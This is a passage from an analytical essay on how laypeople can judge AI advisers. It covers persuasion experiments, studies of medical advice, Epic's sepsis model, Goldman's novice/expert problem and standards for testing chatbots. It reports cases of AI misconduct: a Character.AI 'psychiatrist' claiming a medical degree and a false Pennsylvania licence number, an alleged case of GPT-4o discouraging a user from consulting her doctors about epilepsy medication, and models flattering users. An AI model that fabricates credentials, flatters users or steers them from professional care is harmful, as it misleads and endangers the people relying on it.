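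The experiments also differ from ordinary use in ways that could matter. Three of the four used students at one American university, and the fourth, which used adults from an online panel, gave every group feedback. Participants earned nothing for correct answers. Each had only five short conversations in one sitting, whereas someone who talks to a chatbot for a year may come across clues that these participants could not see. Most importantly, the advisers were wrong because of their instructions. An LLM that errs by accident may reveal its errors more often by hedging or contradicting itself, but its errors would also be harder to suspect because it will be right much of the time.

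For these reasons, we should not expect chatbots to persuade 89 per cent of their doubters in daily life. The difference between feedback and no feedback is more reliable, because it appeared both when participants were unsure and when they were confident and correct.

### Why a human amateur is easier to see through

In the experiment with online adults, Jones and colleagues replaced some of the LLM advisers with other participants and gave them the same instructions. Everyone who received advice also received feedback. Participants ended up agreeing with the LLM in 83 per cent of conversations and with the human adviser in 65 per cent. These figures pool all five conversations, including those where the adviser took the participant's side from the start.

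A good record also helped the LLM more than it helped human advisers. In the fifth conversation, the LLM persuaded 90 per cent of participants if it had always been right and 55 per cent if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51 and 45 per cent, a difference that could be chance. A user's decision to follow the LLM is therefore weak evidence that its record is good (the likelihood ratio is 1.6), and a decision to follow a human adviser is almost no evidence.

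The human advisers may have undermined their good records by explaining their answers badly. When they argued for a right answer, they said something false in 35 per cent of conversations, against about 5 per cent for the LLM. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. They also struggled to defend wrong answers. In the fifth conversation, they persuaded 33 per cent of participants when arguing for a falsehood and 65 per cent when arguing for the truth, compared with 63 and 78 per cent for the LLM. The gap between truth and falsehood may well be smaller for the LLM, but the experiment was too small to settle that.

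A person who doesn't know the subject tends to give clumsy reasons, which listeners can notice. A fluent adviser can give smooth reasons for either answer, so users lose a clue they usually rely on. The comparison doesn't show whether people would trust an LLM over a doctor, since the human advisers were amateurs arguing for answers the researchers had assigned them.

### Ratings of medical and financial advice

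People might be more careful about their health than about the puzzles Jones and colleagues studied. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, and the researchers sorted the answers into high-accuracy and low-accuracy groups. They then ran three experiments with about 100 laypeople each.

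In one of these experiments, participants who did not know who had written the answers judged 95 per cent of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87 per cent of the low-accuracy ones and 81 per cent of the doctors'. A layperson's judgment that an AI answer was valid therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which would raise an observer's probability that the answer was accurate from 50 to 52 per cent. Participants said they were about as likely to follow the low-accuracy answers as the doctors'. In another experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and were no more confident when right than when wrong.

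The physicians' judgements are a weak reference standard, though. Answers in the low-accuracy group were not necessarily false, because an answer could be placed there if most of the physicians had marked it "maybe". The physicians also knew that they were judging an AI. Three of them later graded the doctors' answers and rated the AI's as clearly less accurate, but six other physicians who did not know the source saw no significant difference. Some of the low-accuracy answers may therefore have been good, in which case the laypeople were right to approve them. GPT-3 is also far behind current models, so its error rate is out of date, but the laypeople's difficulty in telling its better answers from its worse ones may still apply.

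Some newer evidence appears to conflict with this. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026), 285 American adults rated personal finance advice written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online forum. They preferred the planner's style to the AI's on nine of ten measures, including trust, overall quality and willingness to rely on the advice. They still preferred it on eight of the ten when the advice carried no label, which suggests that people do not automatically prefer a chatbot's writing.

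But this does not show that they can recognise better advice. Kapadia and colleagues varied only the presentation and kept the facts, figures, main reasoning and recommendation the same, so anyone who trusted the planner's version more was responding to how the advice was presented. The differences were also modest, between a fifth and a half of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings are spread).

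### Losing users while giving good advice

The argument from continued use also assumes that competent advisers keep their users. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment relevant to this assumption. Abstention means that an AI system withholds advice on some questions, usually because its answer might be poor. In the experiment, 455 people made eight financial decisions with an AI adviser and never learned whether they had chosen well. Each decision had two good options and some clearly worse ones, and the AI recommended only good ones. The AI advised one group on every decision. It gave the other group no advice on two decisions, which the researchers picked at random, although they had told this group that the AI would give advice when it was likely to help.

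On the last two decisions, the 115 participants who thought most highly of their own financial skill switched to the AI's recommendation 38 per cent of the time with constant advice and 53 per cent with selective advice. The other participants switched 73 and 68 per cent of the time. The effect of abstention depended on how skilled people believed they were, but not detectably on how often they had chosen well before seeing any advice.

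The self-described experts who received constant advice seem to have grown tired of it. When their own first choice was poor, they accepted the AI's correction 57 per cent of the time early on and 41 per cent later. The advice had not got worse, though the decline is based on few responses and could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute it to the effort of repeatedly weighing recommendations against one's own opinion. But they estimate that relief from that effort increased acceptance by only about 2 percentage points, so there may be other causes.

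Whatever the cause, the two groups accepted advice of the same quality at different rates. The argument from continued use depends on competent advisers retaining more users than incompetent ones, and that advantage shrinks if confident users gradually stop using an adviser that is always right. A developer could also raise acceptance among these users by having the AI stay silent at random, which would not make its advice more accurate.

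### When the buyer is not the user

Users can't abandon an adviser if somebody else decides whether to keep it. Hospitals, for example, buy software that advises their staff. Epic, an American maker of electronic health records, sells a model that uses a patient's record to estimate the risk of sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4 per cent increase in mortality.

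Many hospitals were using the first version of Epic's sepsis model before outside researchers published a validation of it in 2021. Such studies usually report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three outside studies, with a combined cohort of 922,754, and found an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual outside results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Because results vary this much, good performance at one hospital is weak evidence that the model will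 perform well at another.

The number of hospitals using the model was therefore poor evidence that it worked. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* notes that health systems commonly install such tools without first testing them on their own patients. Doctors and nurses on the wards see the false alarms, but a missed case produces no alert, and the staff who diagnose the patient may never look up the score. Some alerts that look false may also have prompted treatment that prevented sepsis.

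In November 2022, Epic released a second version that learns from each hospital's own records instead of using the same fixed weights everywhere, as the first had. The multicentre validation tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, a real improvement. But performance still varied a lot between institutions, and only a small share of the alerts were correct.

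A model can have a good AUC even when few of its alerts are correct, because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients develop it, and that the model flags 16 of them and a tenth of the other 980. Staff then receive 114 alerts, of which 14 per cent are correct. The study recommends that each hospital measure the model's performance locally and plan for false alarms.

Similarly, business owners asked New York City's MyCity chatbot questions, but the city decided whether to keep it online. The city kept it online after it had given unlawful advice. A shopkeeper who followed such advice might have had no trouble until an employee or an inspector objected, and even then could not have taken the chatbot down.

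### Where continued use does mean something

Continued use is good evidence that an adviser is competent when users see errors soon, can trace them to the adviser and are free to leave. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study began adjusting after only a few corrections. Among unsure participants who received feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded 56 per cent in the first conversation but 35 per cent in the fourth, counting only conversations where participant and adviser disagreed. For the adviser that was always right, the share rose from 80 to 95 per cent.

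Feedback worked at least as well for participants who received a one-line recommendation, without any argument, instead of a conversation. On the last question, 25 per cent of those who received recommendations and feedback followed the source that had always been right, and 6 per cent followed the one that had always been wrong. The experiment could not show that this ratio, about 4, was reliably higher than the ratio for conversations.

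People get this kind of feedback on many everyday questions without a researcher providing it. A person who asks how to stop a phone ringing at night knows by morning whether the answer was right. Users can test directions, printer settings and recipes in much the same way. They can also judge some answers using partial knowledge of the subject. Jones and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which people estimated the dates of historical events with the help of numerical advice. Nobody told them the correct dates, but they still learned which advisers were better, perhaps because they knew enough to recognise an implausible date, such as 1450 for the American constitution.

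Users tend to miss rare errors even when feedback is quick. Someone who asked the imaginary program that misses ten blood clots in 1,000 questions about dizziness 20 of those questions would have an 82 per cent chance of encountering none of the misses. The program's popularity would be fair evidence that it handles ordinary dizziness well, but almost no evidence about whether it catches blood clots.

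Users who learn to trust a chatbot on questions with quick feedback, such as how to fix a printer, may also trust it on questions without, such as what to do with a pension, because they take both to the same chatbot. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that even professional financial advisers may wait months or years to see how an investment turned out, and that physicians often never hear whether a diagnosis was right. A chatbot's user is unlikely to find out any sooner, and by then may not remember which program gave the advice.

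## What a layperson can infer from credentials, arguments and agreement

People who must decide before they see how advice turns out can still ask whether the adviser deserves to be believed. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether someone who knows no medicine could tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, gave the question its modern form by asking whether a novice can have good grounds for believing one of two self-described experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinion of her own that she trusts enough to use, and no time to become an expert herself.

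Dela Torre faced what Goldman calls the novice/two-expert problem when her lawyer told her one thing and ChatGPT another. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because she lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that she can still have reasons to think that one expert's reasons are better than the other's. He compares her to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether a witness was there and how good his eyesight is.

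He considers five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by those who certify experts (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He was writing about human experts, and some of these sources lose most of their value when the adviser is an AI system.

### Esoteric and exoteric statements

How much a novice can infer about an expert depends largely on which of the expert's statements she can check. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the expert's field and the novice cannot tell whether it is true, either because she doesn't understand it or because she has no way to verify it. An exoteric statement is one she can check. If a lawyer writes that a court dismissed a case in January and that the dismissal rules out a new claim, the client can look up the date but has to take his word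 for the consequence.

An esoteric statement, one that laypeople cannot check, can later become one they can check. Goldman's example is the prediction that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. It was esoteric for ordinary people in the year 2000, who could only guess whether it was true. On the day, anyone in the streets of Santa Fe will be able to see whether it was right. A novice who sees an astronomer get many such predictions right can infer that the astronomer has some special knowledge, without learning how the calculations work.

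Repairs work the same way. Most people can't say what will fix a broken air conditioner, but they can feel whether the air is cold after the repair. Goldman adds that luck is a poor explanation of success when there are many possible answers. A doctor who picks an effective medicine from tens of thousands probably didn't guess.

### Arguments from a fluent adviser

A novice can seldom judge an expert's argument directly, because most of its premises require specialist knowledge and she can't tell how well they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks the novice can still learn something from how two experts argue with each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the novice may reasonably take this as a sign that the first knows more, even though she can't tell whether the answers are good. Goldman has less confidence in quick, smooth delivery as a sign of expertise,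 since trained debaters and coached witnesses have it too.

This inference works only if ignorant people find it hard to keep answering. An LLM can rebut almost any objection within seconds, on either side, so it is about as likely to have an answer when it is wrong as when it is right. Its arguments still provide some evidence, because the LLM that Jones and colleagues tested was somewhat more persuasive when it argued for the truth, but the likelihood ratio in first conversations was only about 1.4.

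Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that an expert's demeanour is least trustworthy where a convincing demeanour is itself well paid, as it was in the days of the sophists and is now in the courts. Training on human approval creates a similar incentive for LLMs, because it rewards a convincing manner whenever raters can't check the substance.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that debates help a novice even when all the debaters are human. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. A user who pastes a doctor's letter into a chatbot and asks what is wrong with it sets up a debate of this kind, in which the chatbot can keep replying but the doctor cannot respond.

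The more useful parts of an argument for a layperson are its exoteric statements, which can be checked without expertise. Dela Torre could not have judged whether Carr v. Gateway helped her, but she could have looked up the citation in the printed volume and found a different case on that page. A false citation is strong evidence against an argument that rests on it, but a correct one is much weaker evidence in the argument's favour. An adviser with a search engine can cite a real case that does not support its point, and noticing this takes some legal knowledge.

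### When several advisers agree

An obvious way to check a chatbot is to ask another one. Goldman's analysis of agreement among experts shows when this helps. Let H be the answer in question, X the first adviser and Y the second. If both say H, the likelihood ratio for H is

[P(X says H | H true) ÷ P(X says H | H false)] × [P(Y says H | X says H, H true) ÷ P(Y says H | X says H, H false)]

The first bracket is what X's answer is worth alone, and the second is what Y's agreement adds. If Y is a blind follower who repeats whatever X says, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing by agreeing with X 80 per cent of the time whether X is right or wrong, because the second bracket is still 1. Y's agreement counts only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

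Suppose, using invented figures, that each of two chatbots gives a particular answer 80 per cent of the time if it is true and 20 per cent of the time if it is false. One chatbot's answer then has a likelihood ratio of 4, so a user who starts at even odds should become 80 per cent confident. If the second chatbot gives the same answer and its errors are independent of the first's, the combined ratio is 16 and her confidence should rise to 94 per cent. But suppose the two learned from much the same text, so that the second agrees with the first 95 per cent of the time when the first is right and 85 per cent when it is wrong. The combined ratio is then only about 4.5, and her confidence should be 82 per cent, two percentage points higher than with one chatbot.

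Only experiments could provide the real figures for today's LLMs, but there are good reasons to doubt that the models are independent. Developers train them on overlapping text, so a mistake that many websites repeat may turn up in several models. Some apps with different names also run on the same model. Models can share a bias too. Cheng and colleagues found flattery across models, so a user in the wrong could easily consult three of them and hear the same comforting verdict.

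According to Goldman, a second expert can earn extra weight by reaching the conclusion through a separate route, such as her own experiment, or by critically examining the first expert's reasons and finding them sound. A chatbot that looks up the current text of a statute has a partly separate route from one that answers from its training alone. Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement, because if two chatbots contradict each other, even a user who doesn't understand the subject knows that at least one is wrong. She still doesn't know which one, so she is back at the novice/two-expert problem.

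Goldman argues against counting experts on the principle that opinions add no weight unless they are independent. In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that this principle is not true in general. According to Coady, Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption, and the examples of gurus and rumours do not make it convincing.

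The principle might fail when a follower has good reasons for choosing whom to follow. Goldman's calculation takes as given that Y repeats X's opinions. Suppose Y is a family doctor who compared several specialists before deciding whose advice on thyroid disease to adopt. She now repeats whatever he says, so her agreement on any single question seems to add nothing. But her choice of him is evidence that he is good, and if ten doctors each made that choice separately, that is more evidence. Similarly, a hospital that tested six AI models before adopting one has given its patients some reason to trust that model, but a website that simply adopted the cheapest has given its users no such reason.

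Coady concludes with a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. He accepts that there is an important truth behind Goldman's principle, which he illustrates with economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people copy earlier choices instead of using what they know themselves, so agreement among many people may rest on the judgement of the first few. Coady's objection seems right, but it makes the user's task harder, because she has to find out why the advisers agree as well as how many there are. Chatbot companies seldom publish enough about their training for her to do this.

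### "Emilie" and her medical licence

Credentials let a novice rely on somebody else's examination of the expert. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, since a medical school certifies a graduate only after she shows that she knows the facts and methods its teachers consider fundamental. A licence number is evidence of competence because its holder had to pass examinations to get it, but an LLM can produce such a number without having passed any.

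According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator opened a free account on Character.AI, a site where users create chatbot characters for others to talk to. The investigator searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The petition reports about 45,500 user interactions with Emilie as of 17 April 2026.

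The investigator wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. He asked if it could assess whether medication might help, and it replied that this was within its remit as a doctor. It claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and full registration in Britain. When he asked if it was also licensed in Pennsylvania, it said yes and gave the number PS306189. The state says this is not a valid licence number for practising medicine there.

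Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.ai, on 1 May 2026 under its Medical Practice Act, which forbids practising or offering to practise medicine without a licence. Governor Shapiro's administration announced that it was seeking a preliminary injunction to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. The company replied that its characters are fictional and meant for role-playing. Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist* reports the company's argument that every chat carries prominent disclaimers, and that someone who knows an exchange is fiction cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it.

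No court seems to have ruled on the case yet. *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (Holland & Knight, 2026), a law firm's review dated 9 November, describes the complaint and the company's defence but reports no decision. The company was also in bankruptcy proceedings by mid-October (Archer, 2026, *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*), and it is unclear how this will affect Pennsylvania's suit.

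For *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, published by the news organisation Spotlight PA, White (2026) picked ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots and repeated the investigator's approach. Like Emilie, characters on five other sites, including Replika and Talkie, gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted.

A chatbot playing a doctor will claim a licence whether or not its medical advice is any good, so the claim has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The invented licence number shows that the chatbot makes false statements about itself, but not that its medical advice was bad. Depression was a sensible thing to mention to a man with those symptoms. The case is useful because the chatbot's claims about its credentials were exoteric. A layperson can check a licence number or a medical degree without knowing any psychiatry, but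 few laypeople could judge an assessment for antidepressants.

The description "Doctor of psychiatry" resembles instructions such as "You are an experienced tax lawyer", which many people give to chatbots in the hope of better answers. Such an instruction might steer a model towards experts' answers, since LLMs learn from text by experts and non-experts alike, but it gives the model no new facts. Zheng, Pei and colleagues tested such instructions in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2024), giving models from four families 162 roles and 2,410 factual questions. Adding a role did not make the models more accurate overall. Some roles did better than others on a given question, but the researchers could not pick the best role in advance any better than by choosing at random.

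Those models are now old, and the experiment concerns factual questions, so a role might still help with tone or with what an answer covers. But the result suggests that a chatbot introduced as a tax lawyer probably knows about as much tax law as the same model without the title, even though the title may make a user trust it more.

An AI adviser could in principle have a meaningful credential. Utah has let several companies try out AI systems that prescribe medicines. Holland & Knight describe one agreement, with a company called Nolla Health, for acne medication. Physicians review every prescription in the first phase and at least a tenth by the last. To move to the next phase, the system must reach 95 per cent concordance and miss none of the "hard stops". The agreement suspends certain licensing rules and does not license the AI, but a patient who learns that a system has reached the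 last phase still learns something about its performance, because physicians checked its answers. The evidence covers acne prescriptions in Utah, so the patient could infer little from it about the same software's advice on a rash.

### The seller's interests

If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, a novice can reasonably believe the other. Goldman points out that such interests are often among the easier things for a layperson to discover. He cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap may arise because companies sponsor the more promising drugs, but a reader would be unwise to ignore it.

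An AI company that publishes its own model's test results has an interest in them, much as the drug companies do, so a reader has reason to prefer an outside test. The company's interest in any particular answer is usually weaker than its interest in the test results. Character Technologies charges 9.99 dollars a month for a premium subscription, so it earns more if people enjoy their conversations, which favours agreeable answers over unwelcome ones. It has no obvious stake in whether Emilie diagnoses depression or anaemia, though its interest would matter more if it also earned a commission on medication.

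Checking for conflicts of interest seldom helps a user choose between two chatbots, because both companies want her subscription. It can sometimes give her a reason to trust a chatbot over a person, for instance when a financial planner earns a commission on the fund he recommends. But an adviser with no motive to mislead can still be wrong. Goldman also warns that biases affecting a whole field make agreement within it less informative. If every major developer trains its models partly on users' approval, a preference for pleasing answers could be such a bias.

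### Track records

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best source of evidence. Even if she can't judge an expert's answer when he gives it, she may be able to check it later. For example, a novice who can't assess a prediction of an eclipse can still see whether the eclipse happens. She needs only to compare a record of what the expert said with what happened. If he answered before the truth came out, his fluency doesn't affect the result of this check.

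A layperson can't judge everything about past work in this way. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces a customer's brake pads. If the new pads work, the customer has evidence that the mechanic can replace brake pads, but not good evidence that the old ones needed replacing, which is what the customer was relying on him to know. Levy also says he can easily tell when ChatGPT has broken down, because it then produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. But this only shows him whether the program is running, not whether advice written in good English is wrong.

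The record may also belong to a different version of the adviser. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports a suit by the parents of Bowen Wan, who died in February. They allege that OpenAI's GPT-4o model drew up a schedule for reducing her epilepsy medicine and discouraged her from discussing it with her doctors. OpenAI said that the case involved an older version of ChatGPT and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the day after she died.

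The allegations are unproven, but OpenAI's reply is fair as a point about evidence. One model's record, good or bad, does not establish how often its successor fails. A user who trusts ChatGPT because it served her well for two years may be relying on the record of a model she can no longer consult. Goldman allows novices to infer that people trained by proven experts are probably competent too. A good model's successor probably inherits many of its abilities in a similar way, but the user can't tell which ones, because the product keeps its name and appearance when the company changes the model.

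Early luck can distort even a complete and accurate record. If 100 advisers answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about five will get at least eight right. In *Track Records*, Huang used a computer simulation to show what can happen when people act on such records too soon. Simulated scientists try to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once, revises her estimate with more or less error, and adds a prediction to her public record. Everyone can see everyone else's full record, which is far more than a layperson gets.

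In one version, the scientists used only their own tosses, and those with the best records were soon the ones with the most accurate opinions. In another version, they also moved their opinions towards those of the colleagues with the best records. This made the community less accurate on average, and it made a scientist's standing among her colleagues a much poorer guide to her accuracy. Scientists whose predictions had succeeded by luck gained followers before there was enough evidence to expose them, and their errors spread. Once everyone held similar opinions, their predictions were too alike for anyone to tell the better scientists from the worse by their records.

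When the scientists waited until the 51st toss before listening to anyone, the community became much more accurate. Having half of them choose at random whom to listen to also helped, but less. This simulated community was very simple, and Huang notes that a similar simulation by Bruner and Holman gave more optimistic results, partly because its agents learned more slowly whom to consult. Still, the same problem could easily arise with AI advisers. A chatbot that gets a few striking answers right in its first month may gain a reputation, and other developers may then train their models to imitate it. Those models would come to share its errors, which would make the errors harder to notice.

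### Does using the evidence already take expertise?

Levy accepts that all five sources can distinguish reliable experts from unreliable ones, but he argues that a novice can't use them well enough when she most needs to. To know what agreement is worth, she has to know how far the experts depend on each other and whether that dependence is healthy. Scientists rely on one another all the time, and how much they should varies from field to field. To know whether funding has corrupted a study, she has to know how it might have affected the methods. Levy compares her to an epistemic trespasser, an expert who judges questions outside his own field. If a physicist is unreliable about vaccines, a layperson who judges between two vaccine researchers is unlikely to do better.

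Levy thinks people use these criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, and someone who thinks universities are corrupt will not. Both are checking credentials, but the professor's credentials can't show which of them is right. Levy doesn't expect track records to settle the disputes that remain, because where a record is easy to read, people have usually read it already and the dispute is over.

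Levy's reply is a strong objection to using the criteria on climate science or lockdowns, where one side may be working to confuse the public. It is weaker against a new AI adviser, because it assumes that someone has already tested how accurate the adviser is. Competent specialists would agree on the answers to many of the questions people ask chatbots, such as whether two common medicines are safe together. If nobody knows how often a particular chatbot answers these questions correctly, that may be because nobody has asked it enough of them and recorded the results.

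These objections therefore weaken track records least. An AI adviser can invent credentials, and its fluency lets it produce arguments so easily that they are weak evidence of competence. Its agreement with other models can be nearly worthless as evidence if they share training, and a layperson can learn little from its seller's interests about whether a given answer is right. These other sources also depend on track records for much of their value. A certificate is informative if the certifiers know who performs well, which they can know only if someone has compared answers with the truth. Goldman similarly argues that novices can put more trust in credentials and the number of experts who agree once track records have established that some experts are competent.

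It is also easier to build a track record for an AI adviser than for a human expert. A tester can ask a chatbot a thousand questions with known answers in an afternoon, while a surgeon could not perform a thousand operations in that time. The tester can include both hard and easy questions, ask enough of them to rule out early luck, keep each model from seeing the others' answers, and repeat the test when the company releases a new version. Users would still have to trust the tester, as Levy would point out, but the tester does not need to be fluent, and other specialists can check the questions and answers.

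## Testing an adviser against known answers

A test score means little unless the tester states the claim she is testing, chooses cases like those the adviser will meet in use, and settles the correct answers before she sees the adviser's. She also keeps those answers from the adviser and its developers, and doesn't tell the graders who wrote each response. She runs the baseline on the same cases, gives more weight to more harmful errors, and repeats the test whenever the developer changes the model. Several recent tests of medical chatbots left out one or more of these steps, so their headline figures are easy to misread.

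### Stating the claim: DoNotPay's robot lawyer

DoNotPay, which sold legal help by subscription, advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer", able to sue anyone at the press of a button. Its website also displayed a flattering quotation credited to the *Los Angeles Times*. In its *Complaint* accusing the company of deceptive advertising, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site where young people post their own writing.

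The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service worked like a human lawyer, that its employees had not checked the quality and accuracy of most of the legal documents and advice, and that it had not hired lawyers to do so. Some faults were obvious without a test. When a user wanted to sue for assault, the chatbot asked only for a short phrase about the incident, then produced half a page demanding money without the facts a lawyer would need to apply the law. Subscribers complained that some documents were unfit for use, but neither complaints nor lawsuits show what share of the documents was bad.

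DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It had to pay $193,000 and notify everyone who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 (FTC, 2025). The FTC's *Decision and Order* also bars the company from claiming that a product performs like a professional, or making any other claim about its performance, unless it already holds "competent and reliable evidence". The order defines this as tests, studies or other evidence based on professional expertise. Qualified people must have conducted and evaluated the evidence objectively, and the profession must generally accept that such evidence gives accurate and reliable results.

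If a test result or complaint contradicts one of DoNotPay's claims, the order requires the company to keep that record for five years after it last makes the claim. That seems a sensible rule for any seller, because a company that runs five tests and publishes only the best result can mislead customers about how well its product works.

The order sets no pass mark, and "like a human lawyer" is too vague to test. A narrower claim might be that when the program writes a letter for a Californian tenant who wants her deposit back, it gets the sum, legal ground and deadline all right at least 90 times in 100, compared with 70 for a free template. These figures are invented, but DoNotPay suggested the baseline in its own advertising, which warned people against "iffy demand letter templates".

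A claimed accuracy percentage is testable only if the seller states the range of cases it covers. Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* reports that Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found the detector 53 per cent accurate on general-purpose content.

### Choosing the cases

Test cases should resemble the ones the adviser will get in use, including in how much the user can tell it. *AI chatbots are pretty bad at dishing out health advice*, a Straits Times article by the medical data scientist Carsten Eickhoff, describes a study in which 21 AI models had to suggest possible diagnoses. When the researchers supplied only basic details such as age, sex and symptoms, the models failed to suggest the right set of possibilities more than 80 per cent of the time. When the researchers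 added examination findings and laboratory results, accuracy rose above 90 per cent. The second figure may be relevant to a hospital doctor who has those results, but someone at home with a headache has only the basic details.

A 2026 audit in BMJ Open shows how much the choice of questions can affect a result. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that in February 2025 researchers put 50 questions to each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek). The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson who followed it without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm. According to Telegraph India, 30 per cent of the 250 answers were somewhat problematic and 19.6 per cent highly problematic,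 a total of 49.6 per cent.

The researchers picked fields where misinformation is common and wrote the questions to "strain" the models towards bad advice. Eickhoff gives the example of a cancer patient who asks which alternative clinics can successfully treat the disease, which assumes that some of them can. Like a car crash test, such questions help show how a model fails, but they don't measure how often it fails in ordinary use. The results therefore don't show that half of what chatbots say about health is bad, and the researchers acknowledge that their approach may have overstated how common problematic answers are.

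Eickhoff replies that most people do not word their health questions carefully, so the audit's conditions reflect how they really use chatbots. He has a point, since many people must ask about alternative clinics that way. But the audit did not measure how many do, and its result depends heavily on that number. About 32 per cent of answers to open-ended questions were highly problematic, compared with 7 per cent of answers to closed questions, which often had a single correct answer. The audit asked equal numbers of each. If the chatbots had answered each kind equally well but nine in ten questions had been open-ended, about 30 per cent of all answers would have been highly problematic, compared with about 10 per cent if one in ten had been.

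A tester who wants to know how often an adviser is right in ordinary use should draw questions at random from those that people really ask, with their permission and without their names. If she can't get real questions, she can report the results separately for each kind of question, so that readers can weight them by how often they ask each kind.

In October 2026, *Large Language Models Fail One in Four Medical Queries* (Yesil, 2026) reported that chatbots fail to answer basic health questions accurately nearly 24 per cent of the time. The figure matches one in a Penn State press release, *Calling Doctor GPT*, about a study due to be presented at a conference in June 2026. That study, *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), used answers collected in autumn 2024. The result is therefore older than the BMJ Open audit's, although it was reported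 later, and it concerns older models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Those answers came from a competition in which 34 students and staff put real or imagined health questions to a chatbot of their choice and submitted 212 answers. The press release presents this as close to real-world use, and the questions probably were more natural than those in the BMJ Open audit. But the organisers gave prizes of up to $1,000 for the answers that physicians rated best and another $1,000 for the most harmful submissions, so contestants had reason to look for unusually good or bad answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro also produced 140 of the 212 answers, so the overall figure mostly reflects one model's performance.

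### Fixing the answers in advance

The tester should write down the correct answers and set the standard for passing before anyone sees the adviser's answers. A grader who reads a fluent answer first may come to agree with it, as many of the raters in Wen and colleagues' experiments did. The correct answers should also come from a source independent of the adviser. If the tester asks another LLM to write them, the two may share an error, and the adviser's wrong answer will pass.

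The competition shows how much the choice of pass mark can change measured accuracy. Mingole and colleagues had one physician rate each answer's validity from 0 to 5, and they counted an answer as accurate if it scored at least 3, labelled "average". By that rule, 76.2 per cent of answers were accurate. Requiring at least a 4, labelled "high", would have lowered the figure to about 56 per cent, and a reader who sees only the headline figure cannot tell which pass mark was used.

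The physicians also rated each answer's potential for harm, and 32.7 per cent of the answers scored 3 or more, meaning average or worse. Since 23.8 per cent of the answers counted as inaccurate, at least 8.9 per cent counted as accurate despite a harm score of 3 or more.

Neither the adviser nor its developers should have the questions and answers before the test, because a program trained on them can repeat the answers without being able to answer similar questions. This is hard to arrange with a commercial chatbot, since the tester has to send her questions to the company's computers to get answers. She can at least withhold the answer key and save some of the questions for a later test.

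### MYCIN and the graders who did not know

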